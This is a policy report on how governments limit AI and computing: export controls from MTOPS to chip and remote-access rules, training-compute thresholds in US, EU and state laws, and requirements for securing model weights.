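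MTOPS also measured individual machines poorly. It left out how fast a computer could fetch data from memory or move it between processors, and a machine's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. Commerce's technical advisers considered counting processors instead, but experts didn't agree on what a processor was. Industry representatives warned that designers could work around any benchmark once the government had chosen it.

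Since 1998 the law had required the president to justify each increase in the limit to Congress, addressing all potential military uses of the newly freed computers and their effect on national security. The August 2000 justification covered 22 uses, although a government-sponsored study had listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. The justification said there was little danger that most of these countries would use the computers for military purposes, but the study it drew on had said the government lacked the intelligence to judge this.

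GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) made a similar complaint about the next increase, and the 2002 audit repeated it. The departments replied that they were already reviewing the question, but gave the auditors no documents showing this. The auditors found almost no attempt to work out what the exported computers did for foreign weapons programmes, apart from the Energy Department's study, which came two and a half years after the 1996 limits.

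### A new formula in 2006

In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office in charge of export controls, replaced MTOPS. The bureau's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure counted simple operations that cheap chips could by then do quickly for video and sound, and so overstated the chips' value for science by up to a factor of two. The new measure counts only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector machines, specialised computers that apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for the rest. The limit was 0.75, so an ordinary machine reached it at 2.5 trillion operations per second and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion.

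The weights made the measure a better proxy because they separated rare machines of military interest from common ones. But officials still based the limit partly on what they could control, citing Chinese clusters that already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. In the 2006 notice, the agency also admitted that it had repeatedly overlooked an old figure of 500 MTOPS in another part of the regulations while raising the main limit. A separate control for countries accused of supporting terrorism still began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of a 1980s Intel 386 chip.

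Export limits on encryption, which scrambles data with a secret key, aged worse. In the 1990s American companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, a length that intelligence agencies could break but the government hoped others could not. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 networked computers. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possibilities. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that cost under $250,000. Two months later the government said it would allow 56-bit exports to most countries, and in January 2000 it dropped the length limits for most retail products. By then short keys gave customers very little protection, and foreign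 companies could sell products with longer ones. Some web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit them.

### Chips designed to fit the rule

The newer limits apply to the chips used for AI. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes them as part of an effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power needed to develop and run the most advanced AI models. The first rule, of October 2022, set two limits, and a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it reached both. One was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The other was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

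Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold the A100, which performed 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800, a similar version of its next chip. Slower exchange makes it harder to train a large model, because thousands of chips share the work and constantly pass results to one another. Engineers can partly make up for this, however. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek described training V3, a strong model for its time, on 2,048 H800s.

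The bureau revised the rule in October 2023. It dropped the limit on data exchange, which Nvidia had designed around, and kept 4,800 as a limit on performance alone. It also added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, so that companies could not avoid the limit by selling several small, powerful chips in place of a large one. A lower limit, starting at 2,400, applied to less dense chips.

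Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. It also had faster memory than the H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. Fast memory matters a great deal when a finished model is answering users, but the 2023 formula did not count memory. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway, and that summer it agreed to grant licences. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which scores about 15,800, more than three times the main limit.

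Exporters can now get a licence to sell the H200 to China, but few of the chips had arrived by mid-2026. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August China let in the first H200s, for ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster. Because the performance limit only triggers a review, its effect on exports depends on how strict the reviewers are.

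### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company could use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in another country. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes this as a loophole in the limits on physical sales. The bureau moved to close it in November 2026, with the stated aim of preventing companies from getting around the existing limits through data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

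Since 19 November 2026, anyone who supplies advanced chips has needed a licence if they know a data centre will use them to give companies with headquarters or a parent in China, or in certain other countries, computing above a set limit. The limit is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that work as one count together, so an operator can't split a customer's work between two buildings to stay below it. Operators that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. It formally ends most of a January 2025 plan that included a control on exporting model weights.

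The remote-access rule still counts chips, but it also depends on what the owner does with them, since the same data centre needs no licence if its customers are American. This brings it close to a use rule and makes it harder to check. An inspector can read a chip's score from its specification, but has to trace a customer's ownership to learn who is renting the chip.

### What a leaky limit can still do

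The limits may have had some effect despite this evasion. Experts told GAO that home-made clusters were harder to run than to build, because staff without the manufacturer's software had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters did not match the capabilities of a single fast machine. The 2002 increase in the limits therefore gave countries of concern access to capabilities they had struggled to build themselves. The 1998 audit had also found that few foreign firms could supply such computers and that those firms' governments had similar controls, so the limits might have remained effective for longer than officials assumed.

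A limit on rented computing can at most delay a company. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, roughly two months' work for its 2,048 chips. A company renting just under the new limit would have about 760 chips of similar speed and need around five months for the same work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which is some evidence that the limits hurt. But Chinese buyers have been turning to domestic chips, and James thought the H200 had come too late to win them back. A limit that slows these buyers may help Chinese chipmakers grow.

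Such a limit is easier to keep useful when only the number needs revising. Officials raised the MTOPS number three times in little more than a year, but they did not replace the measure itself until 2006, although a 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments had called it a poor one. Congress had written MTOPS into the law, and the Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that replacing it would require changing the statute. With AI chips, the bureau took a year to respond to the A800 and four years to cover remote access.

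Industry also had more say in the revisions than anyone who might have been harmed by a dangerous export that the limits missed. A letter from a coalition of computer companies prompted the 2002 increase in the limit. The government had much poorer evidence about the buyers. In January 2002, about 700 checks on computers in China were overdue, and a completed check established where a computer was but not what its owner used it for.

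## Training compute thresholds and how well they track danger

Export limits such as the old MTOPS ceiling apply to how fast a machine can calculate, while newer AI laws apply to the total amount of calculation a company has used to train one model. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare this total to the distance a car has travelled. A slow car can still travel far, and a developer with slow chips can reach any total by using more of them or running them for longer.

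The usual American threshold for training compute is 10²⁶ operations, and the European one is 10²⁵, a tenth as much. Developers calculate a model's total in one of two ways, because no meter records it.

### Counting by model and by chip

A language model processes its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust each weight to improve the model's predictions takes about four more operations. The total number of operations in training is therefore about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens.

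Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is nearly four times the European threshold and less than half the American one.

For models that use only some of their weights at a time, the formula should count only the weights in use. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion of them for any one token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An official who multiplied by all 671 billion weights would get about 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model far above the European threshold.

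The second method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they actually reached. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so utilisation is often well below half. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 35 percent utilisation:

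20,000 × 90 days × 2 × 10¹⁵ per second × 35% ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations

At 30 percent utilisation the result is 9.3 × 10²⁵, which is below the American threshold. The run crosses it at about 32 percent, so a developer that knows its utilisation only to within a few percentage points can't be sure whether the law applies.

An outsider would find the total harder to estimate, because a chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it uses. The speed in this example is roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip reaches with 8-bit numbers, and the chip is half as fast with the more precise 16-bit numbers. Someone who could see the 20,000 chips but not the software might calculate either 5.4 × 10²⁵ or 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations for the same run. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept either method, as long as the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. With that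 margin, a model near the threshold could fall on either side of it.

### Which work counts

Companies usually train a model in stages. In pre-training, by far the largest stage until recently, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then turns it into a useful assistant through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results.

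In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to the total, or 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. Other companies also fine-tune finished models repeatedly, so someone would have to keep recalculating the total. But they acknowledged that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

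European and Californian lawmakers chose to count training compute broadly. The recitals of the EU's AI Act include compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. California's law includes compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The difference has become important since 2024. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. A model that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for each stage would be under the American threshold by Heim and Koessler's count but well over it by California's.

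The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the changes use more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than most companies could afford.

### The laws and their thresholds

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
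| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 (2024) | 10²⁵ | Notice to the Commission, testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; the developer can contest the presumption of risk |
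| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | A public report on each new model; further duties for large companies | In force since January 2026, with a yearly review of definitions |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | Safety plans and incident reports from large developers | Amended in 2026 to resemble California's law; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Follows California's framework | Safety plans, transparency and incident reports | Enacted |

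California's law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The National Law Review notes that the law's most demanding duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, credits the law with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

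European rules presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", but its provider can try to persuade the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and how many people use it. Officials can therefore correct both false alarms and misses, as long as somebody brings the case to their attention. California's definition has neither exception, so training compute alone determines whether a developer must publish a report on a model.

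The laws also differ in how easily officials can change the number. The Commission can amend the European threshold without a new act of parliament. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covers, but legislators removed this power and instead had the Department of Technology recommend changes to them each year, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. They also dropped a provision that would have covered some models below the compute threshold. Leaving changes to legislators is risky. Exporters had to comply with the MTOPS measure for years partly because Congress had written it into law.

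### The case for a rough first filter

Heim and Koessler called training compute the most suitable metric available for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Their argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's errors in predicting text fall along a fairly smooth curve as developers increase compute, data and weights together. Models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can cause more harm, through misuse or because people depend on them.

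Compute is less closely linked to particular abilities than to errors. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), whose small versions almost always failed at arithmetic before scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² training operations. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, since a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers will hide gradual progress. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing scoring is often right, because a nearly correct answer can be useless. If abilities can appear suddenly, a regulator has a reason to inspect every unusually large model, even if its maker expects nothing new.

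The strongest arguments are practical:

- A developer can estimate the total before training begins, so duties can apply before a dangerous model exists.
- The estimate is cheap, while a thorough test for dangerous abilities is slow and expensive.
- Companies that rent out computers can check the total against their own records without seeing how the model works.
- A developer that cuts its compute to get under the line will normally end up with a weaker model, and so a less dangerous one.

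A compute threshold also exempts small firms. The run of 20,000 chips for 90 days takes 43 million chip-hours, which costs $86 million at $2 an hour. A start-up or university that can't spend that much doesn't need a lawyer to know that the law doesn't apply to it.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from autumn 2024, defends thresholds mainly because regulating models by what they can do, as some critics propose, would require testing every new model. That would mean thousands of evaluations of models that almost certainly lack the dangerous abilities, which large companies could afford and start-ups could not. The article limits its defence to dangers that nobody has yet seen, such as a model that helps an amateur build a biological weapon, because these should appear first in the largest models. It concedes that compute is a poor guide to racial bias or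 fake sexual images.

All of these writers regard the threshold as a screen. Heim and Koessler thought that crossing it should trigger notification and testing, and that the test results should determine which precautions a developer must take. Their one exception was for precautions that start at the threshold and end if tests show they are unnecessary. On this view, anyone who objects that many large models are harmless has misunderstood the threshold's purpose.

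### Hooker's objections and Newsom's veto

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the fullest case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict what a model of a given size can do.

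One of Hooker's examples compares Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023, with Llama 3 8B, a small one that Meta released the following year. The small one did better on common tests. By the six-times formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations and Llama about 7 × 10²³, so Llama used about a fifth of the compute. Llama's better performance reflects better data and longer training of each weight. Hooker added that developers can also improve a model after training in ways that the count does not include.

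If governments insisted on thresholds, Hooker wanted them to be adjusted as the field changes, for instance by covering the top share of each year's models, and to be only one part of a wider risk index. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised real difficulties but had misdescribed both the purpose of the thresholds and their use in existing laws. Both sides agree that the thresholds are crude, so much of the dispute is about how many duties should follow from crossing one.

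California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It would also have covered versions of these models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. A state agency could have changed these thresholds from 2027. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down completely, and the attorney general could have sued them for certain harms.

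Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation rather than a system's actual risks. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". The Livermore weapons laboratory had used almost the same words about export limits that ignored clusters of small computers.

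Newsom's objection was stronger against SB 1047 than it would have been against a pure reporting rule, because the bill tied costly duties directly to the compute threshold. He then asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), they viewed compute thresholds more favorably than he had in his veto. They warned that thresholds based on features of the company, such as its number of employees, could overlook important developers, and suggested that training compute might be the most attractive option, best combined with other measures. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold but mostly requires companies to disclose their practices. By September 2026, alarm over AI incidents had led him to order new safety rules that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies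 to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### How many models cross the line

A threshold meant to spare most developers has to rise as the largest training runs grow. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶, with more models added each year than the year before. Its middle forecast was that a rule covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest so far would capture 14 to 16 new models a year.

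Nobody has a good figure for how many of these models are dangerous. The European threshold probably now produces many false alarms. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has been available to download since July 2024, and nobody has traced a large-scale disaster to it. A false alarm under the AI Act means testing and paperwork, which a company that has just spent tens of millions of dollars on training can usually afford.

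Transformer proposed raising the threshold each time a generation of models turned out to be safe. Heim and Koessler gave other reasons to raise it, such as that more small firms would cross a fixed threshold as chips got cheaper. But they also gave a reason to lower it, which is that better methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on which danger the law is meant to address. If lawmakers worry about abilities that no model has yet shown, they need to watch the leading models, so the threshold should rise as those models use more compute. If they worry about one particular ability, such as helping to make a weapon, the threshold should fall, because each year a smaller model can provide it. A single threshold can't serve both purposes, and it serves the first only if the leading models use the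 most compute.

### Better methods, more practice and longer answers

Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have halved the operations needed for a given level of performance about every nine months. At that rate, the number falls tenfold in two and a half years. President Biden set the 10²⁶ threshold in October 2023, when no known model had used that many operations. If the trend held, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 by using about 5 × 10²⁴, half the European threshold.

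DeepSeek's V3 allows a rough check on the rate. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. V3 appeared 21 months later, when, at the estimated rate, about 4 × 10²⁴ operations should have been enough to match GPT-4. V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ and did at least as well as the original GPT-4 on common tests. This suggests that the estimate was about right over that period, though one comparison can't confirm a trend.

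This also weakens one of the practical arguments for thresholds, that a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model. The argument holds if everything else stays the same, but from one year to the next it doesn't. A developer can end up below the threshold with a better model without trying to avoid the law. The MTOPS limits became outdated in a similar way as harmless computers rose above them, but with a compute threshold the problem is that dangerous models fall below it.

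Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. California includes its compute in the total, which makes the count more complete, but the scaling laws that justified the threshold describe pre-training. An operation used for reinforcement learning may add more or less ability than one used for pre-training, and may add it only in fields such as coding where a computer can check the answer. Two models with the same total can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

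Developers can also use compute after training. A model that works through a problem at length, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, often succeeds where a quick answer would fail. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the main threshold regimes accounts for this. Ansari argues that training compute does not determine the ability of the leading models, and would keep thresholds only as a preliminary screen. The other known ways of keeping a capable model under a threshold mostly build on work already done for an earlier model. The European approach of counting fine-tuning and synthetic data captures some of that work, but a count that stops at the end of training misses the effect of compute used afterwards.

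AI agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing capacity available for running them grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Training totals still matter even though models can do better by writing long answers. Long answers cost money every time, and a stronger model usually gains from them too, so the best results still tend to come from companies that can afford both large training runs and long answers. But regulators have a harder job because a model's ability now depends partly on the budget of whoever uses it, who may be a customer the developer has never met.

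### Claude models under the American threshold

Until December 2026, most of this evidence concerned models some way behind the leaders. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some with considerably fewer. They included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported the statement and McCandlish's view that many recent gains had come from better algorithms.

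The figure would mean less if it left out reinforcement learning, but *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, relays a clarification from McCandlish that it includes post-training. Some of the most capable models of 2026 were therefore not frontier models by California's way of counting.

But McCandlish said "most", and the exceptions may be the models that matter. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of how companies train their models, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. He guessed that the first Fable 5 used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and estimated that the methods introduced in 2026 were worth about a threefold increase in compute. If he is right, a developer using those methods would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match that model, so the threshold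 still covers the strongest models, but only barely. After another year of similar progress, developers could reach the same level of ability with less compute than the threshold.

Nesov's own estimates also show how little outsiders can tell. He had earlier estimated that pre-training the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the disclosure he lowered his guess several-fold and reconsidered his assumptions about numerical precision and chip utilisation, the two quantities that make the hardware method uncertain. Outside verification, which Heim and Koessler had counted among the advantages of compute, requires access to the records of whoever owns the computers, and companies normally keep their totals secret from competitors.

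In California, a company that has trained even one model above 10²⁶ is a frontier developer, but it has to publish transparency reports only for its models above that threshold. McCandlish said the threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic supported 10²⁶ as a starting point when California was considering SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

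McCandlish expected the lower threshold to bring in more Claude models than rivals' models, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. A company that argues for a rule that would burden it more than others deserves some credence, though the statement is also publicity for Anthropic's efficiency. It is unusual for a developer to volunteer that its products fell below such a limit.

### Small models that anyone can run

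Lowering the threshold tenfold would cover many of the leading models again, but not the ones that fit on a home computer. In *Small models, big threats*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) examined test results for more than 5,000 downloadable models. The model size needed to average 35 percent across six tests fell about tenfold in a year. That is a middling score, since the best was 52 percent.

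Puri measured the size of the models rather than their training compute, but the six-times formula connects the two. A model with 30 billion weights, Puri's upper limit for a small one, would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train even if it used as much text as Llama 3.1 405B, which is less than a third of the European threshold and under 3 percent of the American one. Puri acknowledged that developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests without making it more useful, which weakens the evidence.

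The paper also simulates the computing power criminals would need for schemes such as voice-cloning fraud, fake videos and disinformation by automated accounts. Nearly all of these schemes would run easily on consumer hardware. The simulation covers only the amount of computing and doesn't prove that models this small are good enough for every scheme to succeed, though Puri thought they soon would be if they weren't already.

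This is good evidence that compute thresholds miss a lot of harm. It is weaker evidence that they fail at their intended purpose, since their defenders never claimed that they would stop fraud. But the two kinds of harm may not stay separate. If small models keep improving at anything like this rate, an ability that appears first in the largest models will reach small ones some years later, after the original developer has passed every test. A threshold would then have provided time for other defences, such as better screening of orders for dangerous materials. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what governments do in the meantime.

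Puri considered whether officials could lower the limits on computing to catch the small systems too, but found that common business and research uses, such as predicting protein structures or transcribing phone calls, need more computing than the criminal schemes do. A limit low enough to stop the fraud would therefore stop these uses as well.

### Candidates to replace or support the count

Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would also cut the cost of the cheapest covered training run from roughly $80 million to $8 million at the same rental rates, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Proposals for the lower number therefore tend to add a test of company size, because the number alone would no longer be enough to exempt small firms.

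Heim and Koessler discussed a corrected total, effective compute, in which an operation counts for more if the developer uses better methods. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, using methods four times as good as those of a chosen base year. Its effective total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, which would put it over a threshold of 10²⁶. In principle, this correction keeps a threshold from becoming outdated as methods improve. But officials would have to know how good each company's methods are, and companies guard that information closely and would have an incentive to understate how good their methods are.

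Companies have proposed another measure for their own use, pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pre-training loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that laboratories agree not to go below certain levels until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in reply. Loss reflects the result of pre-training, so it captures improvements in algorithms that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

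Tests of what a finished model can do measure its danger most directly, but they are expensive and can miss dangers the testers didn't think to check for. Because they come after training, a company can't use them to find out before it starts whether it will need a safety plan.

California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Under the criteria in California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider whether developers can find out before training if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A count of training operations does well on the first two criteria and less well on the third, while tests of finished models do badly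 on the first two. The criteria therefore favour compute thresholds, even though the legislature wants definitions that keep up with the technology and compute is becoming a less suitable measure as the technology changes.

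## Rules for securing model weights

Training a model produces a file of weights. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which would cost $62 million at $2 an hour. Its 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive and take under two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. Meta lets anyone download the file. Most leading developers keep their weights secret, and a thief who copied them would get the finished model for almost nothing.

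Lawmakers worry about copies of model weights because nobody can recall a copy and whoever holds one can remove its safeguards. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block users, fix weak safeguards and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily. A thief with a stolen copy has the same freedom, though running a large model for many users still takes many chips, which export limits make harder to get in some countries.

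### What developers must promise

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover, among other topics, "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". These practices must address unauthorised changes or transfers by both insiders and outsiders.

The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), developers only have to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A company that honestly described weak security would comply, while one that broke its own framework or lied about it could face a penalty of up to $1 million. Companies may also black out passages that would help an attacker, which is sensible but leaves the public unable to judge the protection.

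SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state. Theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so that clause does not require a developer to report that a foreign agency has copied its best model if no one is hurt. Many state breach notification laws are stricter, requiring companies to disclose the theft of card numbers even when there is no physical injury.

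The European rule requires more. Under the AI Act, developers must provide adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code's security chapter says a developer must set a security goal that names the attackers it means to stop, including insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any others the developer expects.

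The Code's security duties end when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, and they don't cover a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. California's law likewise covers only unreleased weights. A company may therefore have to guard weights that it is free to publish, although they are just as dangerous once published. These rules protect a developer's control over its model, which is a narrower aim than keeping dangerous abilities from the public.

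### Five levels of attacker

Security specialists mostly use a scale from RAND to describe how well a company protects its weights. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed it in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that the defences should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
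| 3 | Organised crime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | The same agencies when the weights are a top priority |

A March 2025 draft of the European Code asked for at least level 3. The final text dropped the number but describes similar attackers.

Because level 3 is defined by the attacker it must withstand, it requires better defences as attackers improve, whereas a list of required devices would need revising. In Kaplow's terms, this makes it closer to a standard than a rule. It is also much harder to check than a list. An inspector can see whether a building has sprinklers, but can't easily prove that an intelligence agency would fail to get in, and a successful theft may never be discovered.

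Nobody has yet shown that a commercial AI company can reach level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements published in 2026, aims for defences that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by institutions whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. Ordinary working habits also put weights at risk. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops, though companies will probably confine them to data centres.

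### The export rule that never took effect

The United States also tried to control where companies could send weights. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. The rule made exceptions for companies based in the United States or in a group of allied countries.

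The rule didn't cover open-weight models, because American export law generally doesn't control published technology. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, arguing that the requirements would burden companies and hold back American innovation.

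The rule never applied, so nobody can say how well it would have worked. Thieves don't apply for export licences, so it could have prevented theft only indirectly, by keeping weights out of data centres with weaker security. Its threshold would also have become outdated quickly. Going by what Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026, most of the Claude models the company released that year fell below it.

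On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers.

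The Chinese list is broader than the American rule, which picked out models by a single numerical threshold, but both exempt what is already public. Neither government could do much else, because a licence requirement can't recall a file that people around the world have downloaded.

### Four routes from developer to harm

Suppose a developer trains a model that could help someone do serious damage. The ability could reach that person in four ways.

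| Route | What leaves the developer | Does a weight security rule apply? | What can the developer do afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | The weights | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Open release | The weights, by choice | No | Almost nothing |
| Distillation | Answers, which train another model | No | Block the accounts, but not recall the answers |
| Misuse through the normal service | Answers | No | Block the accounts and improve the safeguards |

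Rules for securing model weights protect only against theft, so their usefulness depends on how easily an ability can spread in other ways.

### How long a closed model stays ahead

Open release matters most if open-weight models are close behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking an open model's score on a general index of abilities and finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

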